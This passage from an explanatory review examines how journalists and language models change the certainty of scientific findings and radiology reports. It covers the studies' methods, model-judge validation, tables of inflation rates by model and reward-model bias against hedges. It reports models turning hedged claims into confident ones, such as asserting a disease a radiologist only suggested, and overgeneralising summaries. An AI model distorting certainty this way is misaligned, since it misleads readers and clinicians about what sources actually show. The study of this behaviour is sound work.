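Pei and Jurgens tested the common view on certainty itself and got the opposite result. They started with 128,942 pairs of a news article and the research paper it covers, from 273 American outlets. To find sentences that report the same finding, they removed punctuation and common words like "the", reduced the remaining words to their stems, and compared the sets of words. Their main measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of words that two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in both:

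*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

One news story reads "Being bullied may increase the risk for parasomnias" (sleep disorders such as nightmares), and the abstract reads "Being bullied increases the risk for having parasomnias". The two sentences share four of six distinct words, a similarity of 0.67. Pei and Jurgens accepted a pair if it shared at least three words and had a similarity above 0.3, which left 6,586 matched findings. They checked 70 of these by hand, and in 63 the news story and the abstract described the same finding.

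Some of the errors are serious. In one accepted pair, the news finding is that long-term use of an acid-reducing drug may increase the risk of hip fracture, while the abstract reports that the risk was evident only with short-term use. The two sentences share six words but make incompatible claims, so comparing their certainty is meaningless.

Pei and Jurgens then scored every sentence with their trained model and fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant:

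certainty = β₀ + β₁ · news + controls + error.

Here *news* is 1 for a news sentence and 0 for an abstract sentence. The controls include the research field, the journal's impact, the number of authors, and the length and readability of the sentence. The estimate of β₁ was −0.03 with a standard error of 0.01, so news sentences sounded slightly less certain than abstract sentences reporting the same finding.

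The effect is statistically clear but tiny. An average drop of 0.03 on a six-point scale is equivalent to one news sentence in a hundred falling by three points while the other 99 stay the same. The 15 pairs that Pei and Jurgens print as a random sample are probably not typical. In all of them, the news version contains "may" or "might" and the abstract version contains neither. If most of the 6,586 pairs looked like that, the average gap would surely be much larger than 0.03.

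An average change near zero can also hide many increases and decreases that cancel out. Pei and Jurgens found that news was more likely than abstracts to express uncertainty about numbers, the size of effects and probability. They suggest that journalists may replace exact figures with words like "roughly" to make a story easier to read. This makes a claim less precise, but it doesn't necessarily mean the writer doubts the result.

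### Could the missing verbs explain the difference?

Pei and Jurgens identified findings in the news by looking for reporting verbs such as "conclude" and then deleted those verbs, but they kept sentences from abstracts whole. So an abstract sentence that begins "we demonstrate that" keeps its confident opening, while a news sentence that begins "researchers conclude that" loses its opening.

This could produce part of the gap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one abstract sentence in ten has an opening like "we demonstrate that", which adds 0.3 points to its score. The abstracts would then score 0.03 points higher on average even if every journalist had copied the finding word for word. The results by aspect fit this explanation. Pei and Jurgens found that abstracts more often expressed certainty about framing. Their example of confident framing is "We conclude that A has effects on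 B", and they had deleted that opening from the news sentences.

However, the same step also removed "suggests that", which makes news look more certain. The phrase may matter to readers, since many participants in the experiment by Peters and colleagues described "the study suggests" as a good balance between confidence and caution. Pei and Jurgens also discarded news paragraphs containing quotations, because scientists often express doubts about their own work there, and this too makes news look more certain. Searching for reporting verbs has the opposite effect, because it misses every news sentence that states a finding outright without attributing it to a researcher or study. These may well be the most confident sentences in the story. Because there are biases in both directions and the estimate is so close to zero, the true difference could be positive or negative.

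Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, avoided the problem with the verbs in their comparison. They used a classifier to pick out sentences that report results or conclusions, and kept those sentences whole in both news and papers. To match them, they built SPICED, a dataset of 6,000 pairs of a finding from a paper and a finding from a news story or tweet. People with a degree in a relevant subject scored 3,600 of the pairs from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (completely the same). The rest were obvious matches or mismatches and were scored automatically. A model trained on these scores then selected 1.1 million pairs from news stories and the full text of papers.

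Journalists' wording still came out as less certain than the wording of abstracts, so the deleted verbs cannot fully explain the difference. But it was more certain than the wording of the limitations sections in the same papers. This fits the earlier observation that scientists state a result with different certainty in different parts of a paper. A news sentence such as "The drug probably reduces relapses" can be less certain than a paper's abstract but more certain than its limitations section.

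The new comparison also has weaknesses. The model accepted pairs with a predicted score above 3, where 3 means only "somewhat similar". It found about 41 pairs per news story, so it must have often matched one news sentence with several sentences from the paper. Wright and colleagues also used Pei and Jurgens's model to score certainty, so any systematic error in that model would affect both studies.

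### Pairs rated by people

In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) had people, rather than a model, judge the certainty of paired findings. They took 800 pairs (1,600 findings) from SPICED, choosing pairs with a matching score above 4 and leaving out those with almost identical wording. About three-fifths of the reported findings came from science news and the rest from Twitter. Three people with a degree in the field or a closely related one rated each finding as uncertain, somewhat uncertain, somewhat certain or certain.

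The certainty label changed in 60% of the pairs. It rose in about 33%, so it must have fallen in about 27%. Most changes were small, and the most common was from "somewhat certain" to "certain". When the two certain levels were merged, and the two uncertain levels were too, 15% of the certain findings became uncertain and 13% of the uncertain findings became certain. Most findings sounded fairly certain to begin with, so the 15% probably represents more findings than the 13%, and large changes may have gone towards caution more often than towards confidence.

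Wührl and colleagues rated causality separately from certainty, so their ratings can show a claim becoming causally stronger and less certain at once. In their opening example, a paper confidently reports a *correlation* between fathers' conversations about weight and unhealthy dieting in adolescents. The news report says that talking to children about their weight *could* lead to eating disorders. The claim has moved from an association to a possible cause, which is exaggeration on the seven-level scale that Sumner and colleagues used, but it is also stated with less certainty.

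### How many of the changes are noise?

The raters often disagreed about the same sentence. The average rank correlation between two raters was 0.44, where 1 means they put the findings in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Cohen's κ, which measures how often they chose the same level after allowing for chance, was only 0.20.

To see how this affects a comparison, suppose a journalist copies 100 findings word for word, and one person rates the originals while another rates the copies. In the invented results below, each level appears equally often, the rank correlation is exactly 0.44, and κ is exactly 0.20.

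| Rating of the original | Copy: uncertain | Copy: somewhat uncertain | Copy: somewhat certain | Copy: certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 12 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Somewhat uncertain | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Somewhat certain | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Certain | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 |

Only the 40 findings on the diagonal received the same rating twice. The other 60 appear to have changed, 30 upwards and 30 downwards, although their wording is identical. When the levels are merged into two, 16 of the 50 certain originals (32%) appear to have become uncertain, and 16 uncertain originals appear to have become certain.

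The match with the reported 60% is partly a coincidence, because Wührl and colleagues did not compare single ratings. They combined the three ratings of each finding with MACE, a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. This reduces the noise from careless answers and random slips. By the standard formula for averages, two independent sets of three ratings would have a correlation of about

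3 × 0.44 / (1 + 2 × 0.44) ≈ 0.70.

That is a considerable improvement, but the noise is still not negligible. If perceived certainty follows a bell curve and the four levels divide it into equal groups, then at a correlation of 0.70, about half of all pairs with unchanged certainty would still get different labels. The exact figure depends on how MACE combines the ratings and how often people use each level. Even so, the 60% figure clearly doesn't measure how often journalists or Twitter users changed the certainty of a finding.

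Combining ratings doesn't correct for unclear instructions, which affect every rater. The label descriptions gave "Overconsumption of sugar can cause diabetes" as an example of "somewhat uncertain", but "Sunscreen can prevent skin cancer" as an example of "somewhat certain". Both sentences use "can" the same way, so a careful rater could defend either label. MACE also had little data on each annotator, since each rated only 12 findings. A combined label also can't resolve real differences in how readers interpret "can".

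A better design would show raters both versions of a finding and ask which sounds more certain. A rater who takes "may" to express strong doubt would apply the same standard to both, and raters could also answer "no difference". Wührl and colleagues used this method for generality but not for certainty.

The balance between rises and falls is more informative than the total, because random errors should raise and lower certainty about equally often. The rounded percentages imply about 264 rises and 216 falls. Tossing a coin 480 times would give a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time, so there may be a slight overall tendency to inflate certainty. This is compatible with the slight deflation that Pei and Jurgens found, because they used only abstracts, while SPICED draws its findings from full papers, including the more tentative sections.

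### A defensible human baseline

These studies disagree mostly because they use different measures. Sumner and colleagues counted stories that moved up a causal scale, Pei and Jurgens averaged predicted certainty over pairs, and Wührl and colleagues counted pairs with different labels. The same news stories could produce a rate near 40% by the first measure, an average near zero by the second and a rate of 60% by the third. Belem and colleagues report a certainty distortion rate of 23.9% for the human-written news texts they used as a check on language models, and that figure also depends on their detection method.

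Results also depend on which fields are sampled. In Wührl and colleagues' data, certainty rose in 43.5% of the computer science pairs, but in 29% to 32% of those from medicine, psychology and biology. A sample with more computer science would therefore give a different overall rate, even if journalists covered each field as they do now. Scientists' own writing also varies by field. In Thelwall's study, a language model rated claims as strongest in the formal sciences and weakest in the humanities and social sciences.

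Rates of overstatement also vary from year to year. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of British press releases on observational studies overstated causal claims in 2014 and 13% in 2015. The 95% confidence intervals (16% to 45% and 6% to 25%) overlap, so some or all of the drop could be due to chance. Figures for causal claims outside Britain are similar. Bratton and colleagues cite a German study, *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, in which 45% of medical news headlines made stronger causal claims than the journal article.

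The evidence that the outlet matters is weaker, at least for certainty. Certainty rose in 33.0% of the news pairs and 32.9% of the tweet pairs that people rated. When Wührl and colleagues automatically labelled more than 100,000 further pairs, most tweets appeared to raise certainty, and news did so less often. But their classifier makes many mistakes and could be responding to the informal style of tweets. Wright and colleagues found that general news outlets depart further from the content of papers than press releases and specialist science outlets do, though this result concerns information as a whole, not certainty.

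The most defensible human baseline is therefore that news stories state findings with about the same certainty as abstracts on average, though some findings become more certain and others less. None of these studies supports a single percentage for how often journalists inflate certainty. A test of whether a language model does worse should have the same raters compare human and model versions of the same passages, and should include some exact copies to measure how often raters report a change where there is none.

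## How language models change certainty when they rewrite a text

Belem and colleagues had language models rewrite passages, then used a model judge (a language model that compares texts in place of a person) to decide which version sounded more certain. They checked a sample of its answers against human ones. This comes close to a fair test, in which people would make the comparison.

In one example, a radiologist reported more empty space than usual behind the breastbone on a chest X-ray and gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the radiologist's sentence and attributed the space to COPD. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might start treating a disease that the radiologist had merely raised as a possibility.

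The test used 397 scientific findings from SPICED, a dataset of matched papers and news stories, and 800 sentences from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote each scientific finding as a *New York Times* journalist would and simplified each radiology sentence for patients. An earlier certainty model had rated half of the radiology sentences as uncertain, a far larger share than in an ordinary report.

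### Counting the changes

The *certainty distortion rate* (CD) is the share of pairs in which the certainty difference δ (rewrite minus source) is not zero:

CD = (pairs with δ ≠ 0) / (all pairs).

It has an upward part, CD↑, for pairs with δ above zero, and a downward part, CD↓, for pairs with δ below zero. Here is an invented set of five pairs:

| Source | Rewrite | Source certainty | Rewrite certainty | δ |
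|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug may reduce relapses | The drug reduces relapses | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| The drug might reduce relapses | The drug probably reduces relapses | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| The drug reduces relapses | The drug seems to reduce relapses | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| The drug probably reduces relapses | The drug is likely to reduce relapses | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| The drug reduces relapses | The drug lowers the number of relapses | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

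Certainty changed in three of the five pairs, so CD is 60%. It rose in two pairs (CD↑ is 40%) and fell in one (CD↓ is 20%). The average δ is only 0.08 because the fall in the third pair cancels part of the rises and the last two pairs don't change. In the same way, news can match abstracts in average certainty even when the certainty of many individual findings changes.

The rate ignores the size of a change. If the first difference were 0.01 instead of 0.4, CD would still be 60%.

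### Comparing two texts instead of scoring each one

Belem and colleagues found that scoring the source and the rewrite separately and subtracting one score from the other misses much of the inflation in certainty. They took 400 other findings from SPICED and had two language models edit only the certainty wording, so that each finding had a weaker and a stronger version. They scored all the versions with a SciBERT model trained on the ratings that Wührl and colleagues had collected. A sentence's score, from −1 to 1, was the probability of the "certain" class minus that of the "uncertain" class.

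The median score fell by 1.03 for the weakened sentences but rose by only 0.04 for the strengthened ones. The scores *saturate*, meaning that a typical finding already scores so close to the top of the scale that a stronger version can hardly score higher. For example, Pei and Jurgens's model gave a finding that began "These findings suggested" a 0.997 probability of being certain in its framing. When the opening was changed to "These findings strongly support", the probability rose to 0.999.

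A newer model doesn't solve this by itself. When GPT-5.4 nano scored sentences one at a time, it often gave the original and edited versions identical scores. Comparing the two sentences directly is easier, because a judge can tell that "strongly support" is firmer than "suggested" without scoring either one. With this method, GPT-5.4 mini identified the direction of the change in 99 of 100 weakened pairs and 91 of 100 strengthened pairs. Those edits were easy to spot, since many only replaced "is" with "may" or inserted "definitely".

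### How the judge reaches a label

For the main experiments, GPT-5.4 mini compared every source with its rewrite in five steps:

1. The judge receives the two texts as "Text A" and "Text B", with no indication of which is the source.
2. It explains what makes each text sound certain or uncertain, then chooses "Clearly A", "Slightly A", "No Clear Difference", "Slightly B" or "Clearly B".
3. It repeats the comparison with the texts in the opposite order, because model judges can favour a text for its position.
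4. A program converts both answers into a statement about the source and the rewrite, on a scale from −2 (source clearly more certain) to 2 (rewrite clearly more certain).
5. If the answers match, the label stands. If they agree on the direction but not the strength, the weaker label counts. If they disagree on the direction, the pair counts as unchanged.

If the judge rates the rewrite "clearly" more certain in one order and "slightly" more certain in the other, the result is "slightly", or 1 on the scale.

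Answers from the two orders conflicted for 7% to 13% of the scientific paraphrases and 10% to 18% of the news rewrites, depending on the model. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, reviewed the conflicts and classified half of them as ties, 11.3% as decreases and 4.2% as increases. It could not settle most of the rest. Treating every conflict as unchanged therefore misses some real shifts, but only in about 2% of all pairs even when 15% are in conflict.

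### Agreement with people

To check the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 American adults with university degrees compare scientific sentences with paraphrases or news rewrites of them. Each person rated 20 of the 240 pairs, so each pair received about 11 ratings on average. The participants chose from the same five options as the judge and did not know that a language model had written one text in each pair.

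The raters agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's α of about 0.25. This may be partly because many of the differences were slight.

Averaging the ratings gives a more stable standard. The researchers compared each participant's ratings with the consensus, which was the mean rating of everyone else, using Kendall's τ. This is 1 when two sets of ratings put the pairs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average person scored 0.34 and the judge scored 0.47. If we ignore ties, the judge ordered two pairs the same way as the consensus about 73% of the time, compared with 67% for the average person.

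So the judge is a reasonable substitute for one human rater for ranking pairs, but that does not show that its inflation rates are accurate. A judge that shifted nearly every answer one step towards rating the rewrite as more certain could still rank the pairs well, while reporting far more inflation than people see. The human check also included no radiology sentences, although two of the four tasks use them.

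### Rates by task and model

The table gives the share of rewrites in which the judge found any change in certainty.

| Model | Scientific paraphrase | News rewrite | Radiology paraphrase | Radiology simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
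| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

News rewriting changed certainty most often. For example, one source text states that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed this to "Scientists have discovered", and Gemini and Qwen3 made nearly the same change. GPT-5.4 nano, which changed certainty least often in news rewriting, kept "provide evidence".

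Most models inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it. On scientific text, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 were exceptions, doing both roughly equally often. On radiology text, Llama 3.3 inflated certainty only 0.6 times as often as it deflated it.

Hedged sentences have more room to gain certainty than confident ones, so some inflation of hedged sources is expected. To test whether this fully explains the inflation, the researchers ranked the sources by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano inflated 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sources, but the models deflated only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. If limited room were the whole explanation, the two ranges should be similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini also inflated about 20% of the sources that were already highly certain, for example by changing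 "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

Shortening also explains some of the added certainty, because a model that shortens a sentence might cut hedges such as "may" or "the evidence suggests". Shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty. But in news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still raised certainty about half the time.

The difference between science and radiology is harder to interpret because the instructions also differed. For scientific paraphrases, the models had to avoid copying phrases from the source, so they had to replace phrases such as "may reduce", and few substitutes have exactly the same strength. The radiology paraphrase prompt had no such rule, and the simplification prompt required the models to keep all clinical information and add no interpretation. Belem and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because models have less prior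 knowledge about a particular patient than about scientific claims in general, but the prompts could account for at least part of it.

### How many of these changes are real?

Most of the changes were small. When only rewrites that the judge rated "clearly" more or less certain are counted, the share of news rewrites that changed certainty drops from 44–75% to 4–16%. The 75% figure therefore includes changes that many readers would not notice. Four of the five models still made more clear increases in certainty than clear decreases, with ratios between 1.4 and 1.8.

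Some of the detected changes are probably false alarms. In an appendix, the researchers report the judge's results on 100 pairs in which the editing models had been told to leave certainty alone. The judge found an increase in certainty in 9 pairs, a decrease in 4 and no difference in 62, and gave inconsistent answers for 25. Inconsistent pairs count as unchanged, so the false-alarm rate is 13%.

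A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let *s* be the true share of rewrites with a change, *d* the share of real changes that the judge detects, and *f* the share of unchanged pairs that it wrongly flags. The observed rate is then

*r* = *sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*.

With *f* = 0.13 and *d* = 0.95 (the average of 99% and 91%), solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*r* − 0.13) / 0.82.

An observed rate of 75.3% would mean a true rate of about 76%, so false alarms barely affect the highest figures. But an observed rate of 37.5% would mean a true rate of about 30%, and the 12.5% observed for GPT-5.4 nano's radiology simplifications would fall to roughly zero.

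These corrections are only approximate. The 100 pairs come from a test with an earlier prompt that offered three options instead of five, and the option "slightly" could make the judge quicker to report a change. Ordinary rewrites also change more words than the controlled edits did, which creates more chances for false alarms and makes real changes harder to isolate. Some of the 13 alarms may also have been correct. When three of the researchers rated a sample of the controlled pairs, they agreed much less about the supposedly unchanged pairs (κ ≈ 0.22) than about the rest (0.74).

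The judge may also be biased towards rating a language model's prose as slightly more confident than a scientist's. The split of 9 increases to 4 decreases resembles the excess of inflation in the main results, although with so few cases it could easily be chance. The SciBERT model offers a partial check. It detected changes less often than the judge, in 25% to 42% of the scientific rewrites and 3% to 13% of the radiology ones, but it also detected more inflation than deflation for most models. That is good evidence for the direction of the main results, since saturation makes SciBERT bad at detecting inflation. However, it does not confirm every exception, because its scores show that Llama 3.3 inflated radiology paraphrases far more often than it deflated them, the opposite of the judge's result.

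The judge also seems to count some changes that don't concern certainty. In one pair listed as inflation, "a statistically significant difference" in sleep scores became "substantially superior" sleep. The rewrite exaggerates the size of the effect, but the source already stated without hedging that there was one.

### The comparison with human news

The judge found a change in 23.9% of the human-written news sentences that SPICED pairs with these findings. Every model had a higher rate, from 44.3% to 75.3%. This comparison is more informative than one between rates from different studies, because the same judge assessed both sets, but Belem and colleagues don't regard it as controlled. The journalists had whole papers to draw on and their own editorial goals, while the models had a single sentence and a short instruction.

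The result suggests that models asked to write like journalists changed certainty more than real journalists did. The 23.9% is not a general rate for humans, because such rates depend heavily on how a study measures change.

### Larger models

Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from three of the families on the two tasks with the highest rates in each domain. They report total and upward rates, and the downward rates below are the total minus the upward rate.

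| Model | News: inflated | News: deflated | Radiology: inflated | Radiology: deflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
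| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Larger models still changed certainty often, but the direction varied. Inflation in news rewriting fell steadily from the smallest Claude model to the largest. GPT-5.4 deflated news findings twice as often as it inflated them, but it mostly inflated radiology sentences. The claim that language models make text more certain is therefore too broad, even for the models in this study. The larger Claude and Gemini models are also newer versions, so they differ from the smaller ones in more than size.

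GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest total rates and was also the judge, so its judgements might have been biased towards its own writing. SciBERT ranked the GPT models in the same order, which makes this bias less likely.

### Repeated rewriting

A text may pass through several rewrites, for example when someone summarises a summary. To simulate this, each model paraphrased the source, then its own output four times, and the judge compared all five versions with the source. On scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first rewrite. On radiology sentences, inflation kept growing while deflation stayed roughly flat. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five.

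After five rewrites, 40% of the sentences had inflated certainty. The later rewrites added to the total, but less than the first did. If each rewrite had inflated 20% of the remaining sentences and no sentence had reverted, the total would have been 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. One chain began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). The next version said that effusions "may be present", which looks like a harmless change, but a later one said that they "are present".

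Radiology sentences may be more prone to losing hedges because they contain more of them. The radiology sources had 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. The two sets differ in many other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) followed a much longer chain, in which language models passed on a text 100 times. Language expressing balance, which includes hedges and mentions of tensions and trade-offs, fell by 63%. On average, fewer than one of the text's three original perspectives survived. The hedges may often have disappeared along with the claims they qualified, so the drop doesn't show how many surviving claims became more certain.

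### Whole documents

Belem and colleagues also had the five original models paraphrase or summarise 500 research abstracts, and paraphrase or simplify the findings sections of 800 radiology reports. The judge matched the claims or sentences that appeared in both versions, then compared their certainty. It found that certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims from abstracts and 2% to 5% of the matched sentences from reports. In abstracts, the models raised certainty 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it. In reports, the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 4.6.

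These results do not show that models handle documents better than single sentences. The matching step gives the judge a harder task, and the researchers have not validated it against human ratings. It also compares only what both versions contain, so if a summary keeps a finding but omits a separate sentence that calls for further research, the lost doubt may not count.

Evidence from hospitals is indirect. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied AI systems that draft notes from conversations between doctors and patients. They compared 62,811 sections of these drafts with the versions that clinicians signed. Where clinicians reworded sentences, they added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all of it from 3,135. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly".

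Overly certain drafts could explain this, but there are other possible explanations. The reworded passages were longer, which leaves more room for hedges, and clinicians in earlier interviews described hedging as legal protection. The study did not compare the drafts with the conversations, so it cannot show whether the software added certainty.

### Prompts and decoding

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what to preserve. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the scientific prompts, one after another, telling the model to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate (that is, not to add unsupported content), and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average rate of certainty changes fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

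The first two instructions reduced the number of changes without removing the bias towards inflation. The third brought inflation and deflation roughly into balance, but about 40% of rewrites still differed from their sources. In news rewriting, the models inflated about 40% of findings and deflated about 25% before the third instruction was added. With it, each figure was around 20%, so most of the improvement came from fewer inflations. This helps someone who cares about the average over many texts, but does little for the reader of a single summary, who still can't tell whether its certainty matches the source.

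The remaining 40% may overstate how badly prompts work. The false-alarm correction above would lower it to about 33%. The paraphrase prompt still told models not to copy phrases, and the simplest way to preserve "may" is to copy it. A prompt that allowed models to repeat the source's hedges might do better.

Asking a model to make fewer changes in general may not be enough, because models tend to alter the tone of what they edit. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that human editors typically changed the amount of each emotion in an essay by less than 5%, while language models changed it far more. In one essay about self-driving cars, the model removed the drawbacks, which is a different kind of distortion but would also leave a reader with fewer doubts.

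Another possible remedy is to change the *decoding*, the way a model chooses each word from the probabilities it has calculated. The main experiments used sampling, which picks at random among the likely words. Switching to greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, increased the rate of change by 9% to 20%, mostly through more inflation.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model paraphrasing "There may be fluid" gives "is" a probability of 60% and "may be" 40%. Sampling keeps the hedge in 40% of attempts, while greedy decoding never keeps it. This also means that random word choice cannot be the main cause of inflated certainty.

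A more promising approach is to compare each rewrite with its source and reject it if the certainty has changed. Belem and colleagues propose this, and they also suggest showing models examples of good rewrites or training models on them. They did not test any of these methods.

### Why do models inflate certainty?

Models do not seem to drop hedges because they already believe the claims. The researchers asked each model for its view of every scientific claim and compared the answer with how the model had changed the claim's certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, too weak to be meaningful. A model's stated beliefs may not be the ones that influence its rewriting, but the radiology results also count against this explanation. A model cannot have a prior belief about whether a particular patient has fluid around the lungs, yet most models made those sentences more certain too.

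Models may instead have learned the habits of each genre. This would explain the spread of "Scientists have discovered" and the higher rates in news rewriting. It doesn't explain why inflated certainty also occurs in plain paraphrases, or why models changed certainty more often than human-written news did. Perhaps they imitate a stereotype of science news that is more confident than most real stories.

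The third explanation is preference training. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a *reward model* to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers without hedges, the language model learns to leave hedges out.

Zhou and colleagues, whose capital-city experiment showed that people rely on unhedged answers, found evidence for each step. When answering questions, models without preference training used more hedges than boosters, while models with it used more boosters than hedges. A public reward model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, openings with boosters 0.82 and hedged openings −1.86. In the human choices used to train it, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts. These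 preferences would encourage a model to delete hedges such as "may", but not to add boosters such as "clearly".

Those models date from 2023 or earlier, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that newer reward models have a similar bias. Every tested reward model significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged one. Their accuracy in choosing the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer contained a hedge.

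This evidence concerns answers to questions, where a hedge can make an answer less useful. It doesn't show that the same training causes inflation in rewriting, where the hedge comes from the source. Preference training also can't fully explain the inflation, because Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4 went through it too, and in some tasks they deflated certainty more than they inflated it. A direct test would have the same model rewrite the same sentences before and after preference training. *One Bias After Another* also describes a method that reduced the penalty on hedges in all the reward models tested, so researchers could train one model with this correction and one without it, then compare their rewrites.

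### Newer models can lower certainty

Belem and colleagues ran their experiments between March and May 2026, and developers have since released newer models. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* tested several of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. Each model received a prompt to revise a paragraph so that it would hold up under peer review. A model judge then checked whether and how the revision had changed each of the original claims.

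GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 12% for Claude Opus 5.5. It also retracted 7.9%, writing that the evidence did not establish them. No other model retracted more than 1%. A request to address a reviewer's likely concerns produced even more qualifications. Four doctoral students who read GPT-6 Astra's versions rated the authors' certainty at 3.38 out of 5 after that request and 4.35 after a request to polish the text.

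These results are compatible with the evidence that models inflate certainty. The main figures count only claims that became weaker, so they don't show whether certainty rose or fell overall. The task was also different, since a writer who expects criticism has a reason to add caution. When the models were only polishing, they softened 3% to 11% of the claims and added no more unsupported qualifications than the originals contained.

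The evidence justified some of these reductions in certainty. Two doctoral students compared 58 of the claims, most of which the judge had marked as retracted, with the full papers. Both considered GPT-6 Astra's change warranted for 28 claims and unnecessary for 10. A warranted change still makes the claim less certain than its source, but it corrects the source's overstatement.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added as many unsupported qualifications when the prompt asked for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph, without mentioning review, as when it asked for one that would survive review. Users who want a restatement to keep its source's level of certainty should ask for that explicitly, because a model asked to be accurate may correct the source.

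## Lost and added certainty in summaries and answers drawn from documents

In a document, a claim and its hedge may be pages apart, rather than side by side as they are when a model rewrites a single sentence. A model that summarises the document or answers a question from it has to choose what to keep. If it keeps the claim and omits the hedge, the claim can seem more certain than it did in the source, even if the model copies the claim word for word.

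Take an invented source of three sentences:

> Patients relapsed half as often after starting the drug. The trial had 40 patients and no comparison group, so the drop may reflect the natural course of the disease.

The sentences contain a finding, a limitation and a hedge, in that order. A summary that copies only the finding, even word for word, leaves readers much surer that the drug works than the full passage would. A summary that keeps only the hedge leaves them too unsure, because they never learn that relapses fell by half. Keeping the finding and the hedge preserves the certainty of the source. Keeping the finding and the limitation also works, but only for readers who know why a comparison group matters.

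A checker that pairs each summary sentence with the closest source sentence, much as Belem and colleagues' judge did, would not flag the copied finding. The certainty difference δ is zero for that pair, even though it is positive for the document as a whole.

The problem is worse when a model answers questions. The correct answer to "How much did relapses fall?" is "By half", which leaves no natural place for the doubt. Many systems also search a collection of documents and give the model only the passages that best match the question (retrieval-augmented generation). If the search returns the finding but not the other two sentences, the model can't report the doubt they express.

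### Broader conclusions in research summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts (half from medical journals and half from general science journals) and 100 full clinical articles. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and all of them now have successors.

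Two coders classified each text as *generalised* if its stated results included at least one of the following, and as *restricted* otherwise:

- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation, such as advice to use a treatment

A third researcher coded 100 texts without knowing where they came from. Agreement was high, with κ between 0.79 and 0.95.

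The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained a generalised conclusion. It covers the six models that received both a simple request for a summary and a request with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
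| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made every model here except Claude 3.5 Sonnet more likely to draw generalised conclusions. Across all the abstracts, it multiplied the odds of such a conclusion by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The odds are the number of texts with a generalised conclusion divided by the number without one.

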